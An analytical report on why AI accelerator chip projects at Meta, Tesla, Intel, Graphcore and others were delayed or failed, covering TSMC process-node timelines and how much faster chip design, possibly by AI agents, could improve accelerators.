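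Meta had more trouble with Olympus, a chip for training its largest models. It bought the startup Rivos in 2025 largely for engineers and technology that it planned to use in this chip, then stopped the project within months. At least three explanations have appeared:

- **February 2026:** The design had run into "roadblocks", and Meta was moving to a simpler chip, according to a report relayed by Çıtak (2026), in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*.
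- **July 2026:** The system and package were too ambitious and the software was far from ready, according to Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*.
- **September 2026:** A chip for both training and inference might cost about 30% more, which would be unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. Meta's engineering vice president, Yee Jiun Song, gave this explanation, as reported by 杨, in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*.

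All three could be true, since an ambitious package makes a chip both harder to design and more expensive. But faster design would have helped much less with the cost than with the roadblocks. The planned date is also unclear. 杨 puts the launch in 2028–2029, while KOCPC says Meta would finish the design as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 and start production at least nine months later. If both were official plans at different times, Olympus had already slipped by months or more before Meta canceled it.

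Meta then turned to Phoebe, another chip using Rivos technology. The Information reported in June 2026 that its tapeout had slipped from the first quarter of 2027 to the second. By July, Ma and colleagues reported that the tapeout was scheduled for 2028. Meta had removed some features and cut back others. One person told The Information that teams did little new engineering on parts of the project because they spent so much time reconsidering priorities. Meta also laid off more than a quarter of the 450 employees who had come from Rivos, including some who worked on Phoebe.

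AI agents could have replaced some of those engineers, but the agents would still have had to wait for managers to decide what the chip should do. A Meta spokesperson defended the changes, telling The Information that flexible features are standard practice and that AI models' needs change quickly.

Meta's other chips give that defense some support. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. One chip passed testing in about six weeks, according to an internal memo seen by Reuters and cited in Moveable Feed's *Meta's chip move is real, not theater* (2026). On September 1, 2026, Meta received 12 samples of the MTIA 450. They performed within 2–3% of simulations and ran AI models right away, according to *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026). Song said that the tests had found no obvious design flaws but that months of debugging and tuning remained. Meta plans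 to put the chip into data centers in the first half of 2027.

Meta expected to finish designing the next chip, the MTIA 500, around mid-October 2026 and to deploy it at the end of 2027. That leaves about 14 months for everything after design, close to Jalapeño's 13. The MTIA chips share an architecture that Meta has developed for years with Broadcom's help. Phoebe, by contrast, depends on newly acquired technology, and Meta's teams disagreed about how much of it to use.

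Constant changes can also slow the stages after tapeout. Ma and colleagues report that suppliers have lost faith in Meta because it cancels designs after choosing the parts, and that some now prioritize Amazon's or Google's chips. If so, a company that uses cheap design labor to start and drop more projects could wait longer for parts.

### Too few engineers and too few wafers at Tesla

In 2021, Tesla presented Dojo, a computer for training AI models on Tesla-designed chips. In July 2025, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that the second version would operate at scale in 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Musk was disbanding the team. About 20 of its engineers had left for a startup, and its leader was leaving too. Musk said it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two very different chip designs.

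In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would restart Dojo because the design of its other chip, AI5, was in good shape. This is one of the most direct public statements suggesting that design labor was the constraint. With enough design labor, Tesla could have continued both projects.

AI5, which will run AI models in robots and cars, was also late. In June 2024, Musk expected it in the second half of 2025. He confirmed its tapeout only in April 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Tesla-Samsung AI5 Chip Hits Tape-Out at Taylor Fab on 2nm Process*. Tesla is having both TSMC and Samsung make the chip, and IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026) explains that the versions differ slightly because the two foundries turn a design into physical circuits differently. News that the Samsung version had reached tapeout came in July, about three months after Musk's confirmation. AI could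 probably speed up the work of adapting a finished design to a second foundry.

황's *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (2026) reports that on the July earnings call, Musk still expected volume production of Tesla's AI5 chip around mid-2027. At the end of November, though, 财联社's *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产？* (2026) cited supply-chain sources who thought 2027 unlikely. Tesla gets its TSMC wafers through its Taiwanese design partner, Global Unichip (GUC). GUC reportedly gives its N3 allotment first to Google and Microsoft, whose orders are steadier and more profitable.

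TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder but doesn't give it preferential treatment because of that stake. It bases allotments on each buyer's credit, prepayments and finances. The reported shortage affects only the TSMC version of Tesla's chip, so Samsung could still help Tesla meet Musk's date. Neither Tesla nor GUC commented on the report. Tesla has chosen to put the first chips in Optimus robots and computing clusters rather than in cars.

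If large supplies arrive only in 2028, Tesla will have waited at least 20 months for them after the first tapeout. Finishing the design six months sooner would not have made Tesla a more profitable customer for GUC.

### Finished chips that too few customers wanted

The British startup Graphcore had released two main generations of chips by 2020, and investors valued it at about $2.8 billion at the end of that year. But in 2022 it had revenue of only $2.7 million and lost about $205 million before tax. SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, which was less than Graphcore had raised.

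Intel's Gaudi 3, which came from Habana Labs, also reached the market. Intel forecast $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024 but missed that target. Its chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was hard to use. A good price wasn't enough for customers already used to CUDA. Gelsinger's admission is fairly credible because it reflected badly on Intel's product.

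Wave Computing, another early AI chip startup, filed for bankruptcy in 2020. Others found buyers or partners later. Groq licensed its technology to NVIDIA in December 2025, and its founder and other leaders moved there. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, got 87% of its revenue from a single customer in the first half of 2024 and withdrew its first plan to go public. When it went public in May 2026, its shares rose almost 70% on the first day, according to a Fortune headline. Cerebras had had working chips since 2019. The biggest change between then and 2026 was growth in demand for fast inference, and a startup with less money might not have survived long enough to benefit.

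### Sorting the causes

The table groups the ten troubled projects by apparent main cause. The last column gives an assessment of whether fast, cheap design labor would have prevented the delay or failure.

| Main cause | Project | Plan | What happened | Other causes | Preventable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or faulty design | Intel Nervana | End of 2017 | Launched November 2019, ended early 2020 | Competitor's cadence | Partly |
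| Late or faulty design | Meta Olympus | 2028–2029 | Canceled by February 2026 | Cost, software | Partly |
| Changed requirements | Microsoft Braga | 2025 | Deployed from January 2026 | Staff loss | Yes |
| Changed requirements | Meta Phoebe | Tapeout in early 2027 | Tapeout now planned for 2028 | Staff loss | No |
| Staff loss | Tesla's second Dojo | 2026 | Ended August 2025; Dojo work restarted in 2026 | Changed priorities | Yes |
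| Software | Intel Gaudi 3 | $500 million in 2024 sales | Missed the target | Competitor's cadence | No |
| Wafer, memory or packaging supply | Tesla AI5 | Second half of 2025 | Tapeout in April 2026; large supplies perhaps in 2028 | Late design | Partly |
| Lack of customers or money | Graphcore | Large-scale sales | Sold in 2024 | Software, competitor's cadence | No |
| Competitor's faster cadence | Meta's first inference chip | 2022 | Large-scale rollout canceled | Changed requirements | Partly |
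| Competitor's faster cadence | Intel Falcon Shores | 2024 | Internal test chip only | Changed requirements | No |

Assigning one main cause to each project is somewhat arbitrary, because the causes contribute to one another. Braga's team had to make late changes while people were leaving, and each problem made the other worse. Nervana's late design gave NVIDIA time to release something better.

The explanations also come from people with interests of their own. An executive may prefer to say that a chip was too expensive rather than that the engineers couldn't make it work. Former employees are often more candid, but those who spoke about Meta did so soon after it laid off many of their colleagues. Where these explanations conflict with outside reporting, as with Olympus, the table relies more on the reporting.

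Supply problems are probably underrepresented among these projects. A project that ends before tapeout can't be delayed by a shortage of wafers or HBM, and several of these chips predate the current shortages. AI5 got far enough to have a supply problem.

The table also omits projects whose cancellation nobody announced. In June 2026, Korean media reported that Meta had asked Samsung to suspend work on a custom chip. *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026) gives no reason for the request, and the public would not have known about it without a leak. Many companies must have dropped chips even earlier in development, for reasons that could be quite different from those in the table.

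### How many failures faster design would have prevented

Braga and Dojo are the clearest cases where design automation might have helped. If Microsoft's Braga team could have added a feature and re-verified the chip in weeks, it could probably have accepted OpenAI's requests without a six-month delay, and losing engineers would have mattered less. Tesla stopped Dojo because it lacked the people to design two chips at once.

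In four other cases, faster design would have helped but might not have changed the outcome. Intel might have had a Nervana chip to sell in 2017 or 2018, but it would still have needed software and customers. Meta could have designed its first inference chip for newer models, and it could have discovered sooner that Olympus needed a simpler package. Tesla could have taped out AI5 earlier but would still have had to wait for wafers.

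The remaining four had problems that design labor doesn't solve. Phoebe needed managers to make a decision and keep to it. Graphcore and Gaudi 3 needed customers willing to change their software. Falcon Shores would probably have met the same customer resistance as Gaudi 3 even if Intel had released it in 2024.

If each of the four partial cases had a 25% to 50% chance of turning out well, fast design would have rescued three or four of the ten projects, though this is a rough estimate from a small and uneven sample. The number would be higher if the same AI systems also wrote software, since poor software hurt at least Gaudi 3, Olympus and Graphcore.

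The estimate would be lower if competitors had the same tools. It assumes that only the struggling company designs chips faster, but NVIDIA could also have bought cheap design labor. Nervana's chip might then have arrived in 2017 and competed with an A100 that was also released earlier.

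## How long new process nodes take

Several of the troubled chips lost to a competitor's next generation. Part of each generation's speed gain comes from the foundry's process node rather than the chip's design, and a node takes longer to develop than a chip. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that developing a node such as A14, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. The company makes a similar point when analysts ask about new competitors, so the message suits TSMC. But the history of N2, its newest node in volume production, supports the figure.

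### N2 from research to volume production

Work on a node starts with pathfinding, in which researchers make a few experimental transistors and compare structures and materials. TSMC started research on its 2 nm node, N2, in 2019. The biggest change from earlier nodes was replacing FinFETs with gate-all-around transistors. In a FinFET, current flows through an upright fin of silicon, and the gate (the electrode that switches the current on and off) touches the fin on three sides. A gate-all-around transistor sends the current through a stack of thin silicon sheets and wraps the gate around each one, so the gate can shut off the current more completely. The transistor can therefore be shorter or run at a lower voltage. Designers can also choose wider sheets for speed or narrower ones to save power.

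TSMC moved N2 from pathfinding to development in 2020, when engineers began designing test chips, making masks and running pilot wafers. By 2022, it was setting up a baseline, a complete recipe that engineers hold fixed so they can change one step at a time and see the effect.

Most of the work after that is yield learning. AnandTech reports that a test chip with 256 megabits of SRAM, the fast memory on every processor, had an average yield of about 35% in April 2023 and 70% in March 2024. Yeap and Lin put it at about 90% in TSMC's December 2024 technical paper on N2. If defects are randomly distributed, those yields mean an average of about 1.05, 0.36 and 0.1 fatal defects per test chip. Defects therefore fell tenfold in 20 months, or by half every six months. That is enough time for a wafer to go through a fab about one and a half times.

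Customers need information about a new process long before it is finished. The foundry gives them design rules, models for simulating the transistors, and libraries of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that EDA tools assemble into a chip's logic. Customers build test chips using early versions of these, then redo some of the work when the process changes. For N3, major customers had designed reusable blocks and begun testing them in silicon in 2020, about two years before volume production.

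In risk production, the foundry makes customers' chips on a process it hasn't fully proved, and customers accept that some may fail. Risk production usually starts about a year before volume production, according to SemiAnalysis.

| Stage of N2 | Date |
|---|---|
| Research starts | 2019 |
| Development starts, with test chips and pilot wafers | 2020 |
| TSMC gives 2025 as the production date | October 2021 |
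| TSMC unveils N2 with gate-all-around transistors | June 2022 |
| Baseline and yield learning | From 2022 |
| Risk production under way | December 2024 |
| Volume production starts | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| N2 reaches 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue | Second quarter of 2026 |

The 2021 date comes from *TSMC Roadmap Update* (Shilov, 2021) and the June 2022 date from *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* (Shilov, 2022). *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (Focus Taiwan, 2025) reports that TSMC met its original roadmap. TSMC did meet the date it gave in 2021, but SemiMedia had reported an earlier estimate of four years of development, with production by 2024.

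### Longer intervals and smaller gains

The table shows the gains that TSMC claims for each node. The N5 and N3 figures come from Shilov (2022), *TSMC Roadmap Update*, and the N2 and A16 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. N3E is a version of N3 that is easier to manufacture, and N2P is a slightly improved N2.

| Node | Planned volume production | Actual | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
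|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 | N7 | +15% | −30% | 1.8× (logic) |
| N3 | 2022 | Second half of 2022 | N5 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.7× (logic) |
| N2 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15× (mixed chip) |
| A16 | Second half of 2026 | Start not confirmed | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× (mixed chip) |
| A14 | 2028 | – | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | Nearly 1.2× |

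TSMC's N5 followed N7 by two years, N3 took almost two and a half, and N2 took about three. Tom's Hardware expects A14 in late 2028, three years after N2. N5 cut power by 30% at the same speed, which means 43% more work per watt, or an improvement of about 20% a year. The rate fell to about 14% a year for N3 and about 11% for N2 and A14. These rates are based on TSMC's own claims, and Patel and Koch (2024), in *Clash of the Foundries*, advise skepticism about every foundry's figures until somebody checks them independently.

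Density gains have fallen less than they appear to, because the N5 and N3 figures cover only logic, while the N2 and A16 figures cover a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If N3 had shrunk only the logic on such a chip, density would have risen by a factor of about 1.26, which is much closer to N2's 1.15. But SRAM cells have barely shrunk since N5, according to Patel and Koch, and that matters for accelerators with large on-chip memories.

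A16 may be a bigger step for accelerators than its short interval suggests. At 3 nm, power passes through at least 15 layers of wiring to reach the transistors. A16 brings it in from the back of the wafer through fewer, thicker wires. This wastes less power and leaves more room for signals. AnandTech reported in 2024 that TSMC had dropped this feature from N2P, and in 2026 SemiWiki described A16 as still moving toward volume production.

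TSMC's figures for N2P and A16 together imply that A16 uses 19–28% less power than N2 at the same speed. That is nearly as large as A14's 25–30% reduction, and A16 arrives about two years earlier. A14 lacks backside power, which TSMC plans to add in a variant called A12 in 2029. A company with an accelerator on A16 might therefore skip A14 and wait for A12.

### Experiments that take months

Since a wafer takes about four months to go through the fab, engineers who run complete experiments one after another can finish only three a year. They save time by giving urgent wafers priority, running only the steps that matter for a particular question, and trying different recipes on different wafers in the same lot.

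Suppose a node needs 15 rounds of experiments, each with four months in the fab and two weeks to analyze the results and plan the next round. Development would take 67.5 months. If AI made the analysis and planning instant, development would still take 60 months. If AI also predicted results well enough to choose better experiments and cut the number of rounds to ten, it would take 40 months. Better predictions would therefore save much more time than faster analysis, but they would require simulations that researchers could trust for new materials and structures.

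Rare defects also take many wafers to find. If a flaw ruins one die in 10,000, a lot of 25 wafers with 600 dies each will contain only one or two examples, too few to tell which step caused it. Making small chips also gives a manufacturer limited practice. Patel and Koch report that Samsung was technically first to mass-produce gate-all-around transistors, in 2022, but only in a bitcoin-mining chip and a watch chip smaller than 20 mm². Jalapeño's compute die is more than 40 times as large.

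Rapidus hopes to learn faster by processing wafers in small batches. With large batches, engineers can measure one wafer and assume the others are similar, but small batches may require them to measure every wafer. Patel and Koch expect this extra measurement to outweigh the benefit.

### EUV machines and new fabs

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to increase that by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. By October, it expected its planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML is looking for ways to add more capacity, and in September it began building a second major campus in Eindhoven.

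SemiAnalysis estimated in 2021 that ten EUV machines could support about 15,000 N3 wafers a month. The earlier estimates imply that N2 capacity will rise from 90,000 to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. If N2 needs about as many machines per wafer as N3, that increase would take about 113 machines, more than half of the roughly 195 that ASML might deliver in 2027 and 2028. TSMC also needs machines for N3 and A14, as do Intel, Samsung and other memory makers for their own chips. Newer machines may be faster than those of 2021, so 113 could be too high. A foundry can develop a node with relatively few machines, so a shortage limits volume more than it delays the first chips.

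ASML also sells High-NA machines, which can print finer patterns. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now uses them for some layers of a processor in volume production. Intel has also qualified those layers on the standard machines, so its production doesn't depend entirely on the new ones.

A foundry also needs a fab to house the machines. Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. Shilov (2022) estimates that the building's shell takes a year or a little more and that installing equipment takes over a year. The authorities approved construction of N2's first fab in Hsinchu in mid-2021, and TSMC planned to break ground in early 2022, nearly four years before volume production.

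A fab can take more than a year to start volume production after its building is finished. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive, but planned to install equipment later that year and start volume production in the second half of 2027. TSMC has raised its construction pace from an average of four fab phases a year to nine, which will increase volume but doesn't make any one fab quicker to build.

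TSMC builds the first fabs for a node while it is still developing the process. If AI finished development two years early, the chips would wait for a fab unless TSMC had risked building one for the earlier date. A14 may already face a similar delay. Its test SRAM yield was close to 90% in July 2026, more than two years before the expected start of volume production, while N2 reached that level only about a year before its own volume production. TSMC has kept A14's date at 2028 even though customers' tapeouts are ahead of schedule.

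A14 is TSMC's second generation of gate-all-around transistors, which probably helps its yield, but other parts of the process may not be ready. Fabs and customers' product plans could also be keeping TSMC from setting an earlier date. Shilov (2022) similarly wrote that starting N2 a quarter early might not make sense once the first customers had set their plans.

### What design automation can speed up

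Process engineers and circuit designers set a node's rules together, which the industry calls design-technology co-optimization. One such rule is the height of a standard cell, measured in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across it. Moving the power wires to the back of the wafer can cut a six-track cell to five, making it about 17% smaller without finer lithography. But a shorter cell has less room for wiring and wide transistors, so a chip built from them could be slower or no smaller.

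To tune a new process and its cells together, engineers draw the cells, lay out a trial processor, estimate its area, speed and power, then change the design rules and repeat. AI can greatly speed up this loop because the work is done on computers and needs wafers only to check the transistor models. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) credits most of N2's gains to its new transistors and to NanoFlex, a product of such joint tuning. NanoFlex lets designers mix short cells, which save area and power, with tall ones that run up to 15% faster.

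AI should also make cell libraries available sooner. If a library has 3,000 cells and engineers simulate each under 50 combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation, one revision takes 150,000 sets of simulations. Engineers must rerun many of these each time the transistor model changes. AI could design the cells, check the simulation results and predict some of them without a full simulation. Customers would get up-to-date libraries earlier, but the node would reach production sooner only if libraries were delaying it.

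Porting designs to a finished node faster may offer a larger gain. Rubin and Jalapeño use a version of N3, which entered volume production in 2022, but Rubin didn't ship until 2026. Low early yields on large dies explain part of this delay, and AnandTech notes that most of a new node's first-year capacity goes to priority customers. Design work also adds to the delay, because engineers have to replace cells, redo layouts and verify the chip again. If faster porting let accelerators use each node a year earlier, they would do about 11% more work per watt at any given time. This would be a one-time gain, because new nodes would still arrive every three years.

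Faster porting could also let foundries make bolder changes. Patel and Koch think TSMC limited A16's density gain to about half of what backside power could provide, probably to keep it compatible with N2 designs. TSMC is taking a similar approach with A13, a version of A14 due in 2029. A13 shrinks A14 layouts to 97% of their size in each direction, saving about 6% of the area, and keeps the design rules compatible. If AI agents could move a chip to incompatible rules in a few weeks, customers would have less reason to want these cautious steps.

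Design software can't determine whether a new metal will last through years of use or whether a factory can etch billions of nanosheets evenly. Intel lost a three-year lead at its 10 nm node partly because it switched some wiring to cobalt before the necessary machines were ready, according to Patel and Koch, and better cell layouts would not have solved that problem.

### Has AI shortened process development yet?

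The clearest evidence is TSMC's report that it cut the time needed to validate new machines by over 20%, but this speeds up equipping a fab, not developing a node. If validation took a year, the saving would be about two and a half months. Tom's Hardware also reports that TSMC uses generative AI to find better machine settings and other AI to decide when to clean equipment, but gives no time savings for either. TSMC transferred N2's technology to its fabs 20% faster than N3's, but credits this to a program that links research and factory teams.

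Toolmakers are at an earlier stage. In a statement published by I-Connect007 in October 2025, ASML said its partnership with Mistral AI would help improve machine productivity and customers' yields, but it did not yet report any results.

TSMC's schedules show no acceleration so far. TSMC was setting up A14's baseline in 2024, four years before planned volume production, while N2 took three to four years from the same stage. But most of this work came before the AI agents of late 2026. Researchers could use such agents from the first day of a node started now, but at TSMC's usual pace that node would reach volume production between late 2031 and late 2033. Even if AI cut that time by a fifth, volume production would start in late 2030 at the earliest, so accelerators shipped before then will have to use nodes that foundries are already developing.

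## How much of hardware improvement comes from chip design

Process nodes are largely settled until about 2030, so cheap AI labor can improve accelerators mainly through design. The size of that improvement depends on how much better designs can still get and on whether a shortage of engineers is limiting progress. Past progress is an imperfect guide to either, because some of the best design ideas give only a one-time gain.

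### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, a 2019 study from Princeton, separated what better transistors contribute to a chip from what its designers and programmers contribute. They defined a measure for the second part:

specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors

A model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs estimates how much of a chip's improvement comes from better transistors. It uses the chip's process node, die size, clock speed and power limit to predict how much work the chip could do if its design were no better than before. Any gain beyond that prediction counts as specialization, which includes algorithms, compilers and circuit design.

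The clearest example is Bitcoin mining, in which chips repeat one fixed calculation. Over about four years, mining ASICs became 510 times faster per square millimeter. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and specialization for only the remaining factor of 1.7.

| Chips | Total gain in speed | Gain in specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining ASICs | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 64× | None for the fastest chips |
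| GPUs running games | About 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| FPGAs running AlexNet, an image-recognition network | 24× | Up to 6× |

Switching to a new kind of chip produced a much larger gain, but only once. The best mining ASICs did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimeter as an ordinary processor. The switch to ASICs accounts for a factor of about 1,000, and progress among ASICs accounts for the remaining factor of about 600.

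Neural networks did better than the older applications because researchers were still finding new algorithms for them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the gains from new algorithms to level off too as the field matured. Assuming that transistors would stop improving at 5 nm, they projected that neural networks on FPGAs would get only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster. They called this limit the accelerator wall.

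Accelerators have improved far more than that since. NVIDIA's fastest inference chip went from 261 trillion operations per second in 2018 to 20,000 trillion in 2024, a factor of 77. The study's projection was for FPGAs and assumed a fixed calculation, so these gains don't refute it. NVIDIA changed the calculation by using less precise numbers and skipping some multiplications, and foundries kept improving transistors after 5 nm. The study's warning could still apply once designers run out of ways to simplify the arithmetic.

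### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has published the best-known breakdown of the gains in AI chips. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) shows that peak inference speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X, a GPU from 2012, to 4,000 trillion on the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to Blackwell's B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

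| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the gain to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process node | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2× | 8% |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the last column shows them on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of four counts twice as much as a factor of two.

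Shorter number formats helped so much because the energy needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of the number of bits. As in long multiplication, the circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to four takes three halvings, which would cut the energy by a factor of 64. Dally credits number formats with only a 32-fold gain, presumably because the energy used for other work, such as moving the numbers, falls more slowly.

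Complex instructions save energy by doing more work per fetch. On a GPU, fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiply-add takes 1.5. NVIDIA's first matrix instruction did 64 multiply-adds for about 140 picojoules, including the fetch. That is 2.2 picojoules per multiply-add instead of 31.5, or 14 times less.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since 2020, NVIDIA's GPUs have been able to run at double speed if two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are zero. The rated speed includes this doubling, but users rarely get it. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in their SemiAnalysis article *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that nobody used the feature because it required removing weights from a model and retraining it.

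### Why the process share is too low

Dally attributes only 13% of the gain to the process node. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) explained that this figure measures only the improvement in performance per watt. That measure suits a data center short of power, but a new node also fits more transistors on a die. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 29 times as many as the K20X, which has about 7 billion. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count all of those extra transistors as a physical gain. On the same logarithmic scale, a factor of 29 is about 40% of the total gain, so counting it as physical lowers design's share from around 80% to 60%.

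The B200 also uses more power. Dally's slides give a 5,000-fold gain in speed but a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that power per GPU rose fourfold. Better cooling and power supplies made that possible.

Memory is also missing from the list. The K20X could read about 250 gigabytes per second from its memory, and the B200 can read 8 terabytes, 32 times as much. Each number also takes an eighth of the space, so the chip can load about 256 times as many numbers per second. When a language model generates text for a single user, most of the time usually goes to loading its weights. For that work, the B200's gain is closer to 256 times than to 5,000 times, and much of it came from memory makers and packaging engineers.

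*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, comes closer to Dally's view by treating memory speed as independent of the node. It models a chip moving from 12 nm to 3 nm. Work limited by arithmetic runs 14.5 times faster because the new node fits 6.7 times as many circuits in the same area and runs them 2.2 times as fast. Work limited by memory bandwidth doesn't speed up. If memory-limited work takes about a quarter of the time, the chip becomes only 2.9 times faster overall, by the same logic as Amdahl's law. In a check against two real NVIDIA GPUs, the model predicted a 2.3-fold speedup on a language model, and the measured speedup was 2.1-fold.

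The same article describes a simulated 12 nm accelerator that outperforms NVIDIA's H100, a 5 nm GPU. A simulation leaves out many problems that engineers find in silicon, so this is weak evidence that a real chip would do as well. But the result does suggest that designers can improve on a general-purpose GPU.

### Which gains can happen again

Making instructions more complex can save little more energy. Dally said in Singapore that instruction overhead on current GPUs is down to about 11% of the energy used for arithmetic, so removing all of it would save only about 10% of the energy the two use together.

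Number formats can still shrink, but not by much. Four bits can represent 16 values, two bits four, and one bit only two. Getting to four bits already took several tricks. NVIDIA's 4-bit format gives every 16 numbers a shared scale factor, which raises the real size to 4.5 bits per number. Choosing the range carefully, even if that misrepresents a few extreme values, makes four bits nearly as accurate as six. Dally thinks formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits", but said the next step will be harder than going from 32 bits to 16.

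A smaller number format may save less than before, as with a mode of the Rubin chip that Ibarra and colleagues describe. The mode stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, which takes 3.125 bits per weight with the tables included. The chip looks up the full value and then multiplies at 8-bit precision, so the mode saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't reduce the computation needed for the multiplication.

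Rubin may also make sparsity more useful, because it can discard half of the intermediate results while a model is running, without retraining. As of July 2026, NVIDIA had published no data on how this affects accuracy. Putting more dies in each package would also raise performance, but this mostly means using more hardware, since each extra die takes wafers, packaging and power.

In 2024, Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another ten times more efficient. At the average pace of the previous 12 years, that would take about four years. He expected a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient AI models, which don't need new chips.

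One reason to believe in the factor of ten is a test chip from NVIDIA's research group, which did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with the nine trillion Dally lists for the H100. But the comparison favors the test chip, which used 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, was tested on inputs that were half zeros, and ran at a very low voltage. It was also smaller than a grain of rice and had none of the memory and networking that an accelerator needs.

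### Trends with the number format held fixed

Since formats can't keep shrinking at the old rate, the trend at a fixed precision is a better guide to the future.

| Measure | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of NVIDIA data-center GPUs | 62%, or 73% with sparsity |
| 16-bit speed of AI hardware, not counting matrix units | 36% |
| 16-bit operations per watt, leading chips | 40% |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% |

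The first row comes from converting the doubling times in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The second row comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* and the third from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), both from the research group Epoch AI.

For the last row, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the bit width of the numbers it processes, so running twice as fast on numbers half as wide doesn't count as an improvement. The 49% is an average over a period in which performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The figure also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Epoch AI priced the TPU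 at what Google pays its suppliers.

Gains in operations per watt are easier to divide between chip design and manufacturing process. Dally's threefold process gain over 12 years is about 10% a year, while TSMC's claims for N5 and N3 imply 14–20%. On a logarithmic scale, process would account for between a quarter and a half of the 40% annual improvement. Most of the rest comes from design, which would add about 17–28% a year.

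NVIDIA's Blackwell helps separate gains in chip design from gains in manufacturing, because its 4 nm node was only slightly better than the H100's 5 nm. The B200's rated speed is five times the H100's, but a factor of two comes from adding a second die and another two from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit, which leaves a factor of 1.25. At the same 8-bit precision, the version in the GB200 rack does about 1.46 times as much computation per watt as the H100. NVIDIA announced the two chips two years apart, so performance per watt rose about 21% a year with little help from the node.

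Customers can gain much more than the increase in rated performance. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that GB300 racks do up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as the H100 generation on one large model, though this is the seller's best-case figure. Much of this gain comes from design work outside the chip. NVIDIA credits the larger group of linked GPUs and the software designed for it.

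### Jalapeño against Blackwell and Rubin

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a test of how far one team can get with a new chip design. In August 2026, OpenAI compared it with NVIDIA's Blackwell systems on three open-weight models, using requests with about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 1,000 of output.

| Model | NVIDIA system | Peak work per watt | Time to complete a response | Top output speed for one user |
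|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.7× shorter | 2.7× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 3.6× shorter | 4.1× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 3.4× shorter | 3.8× |

OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño did 54 to 104 times as much work per watt when it matched the NVIDIA systems' fastest output. Those ratios are a poor guide to typical use, because a GPU system at its fastest setting serves very few users and leaves most of its arithmetic units idle.

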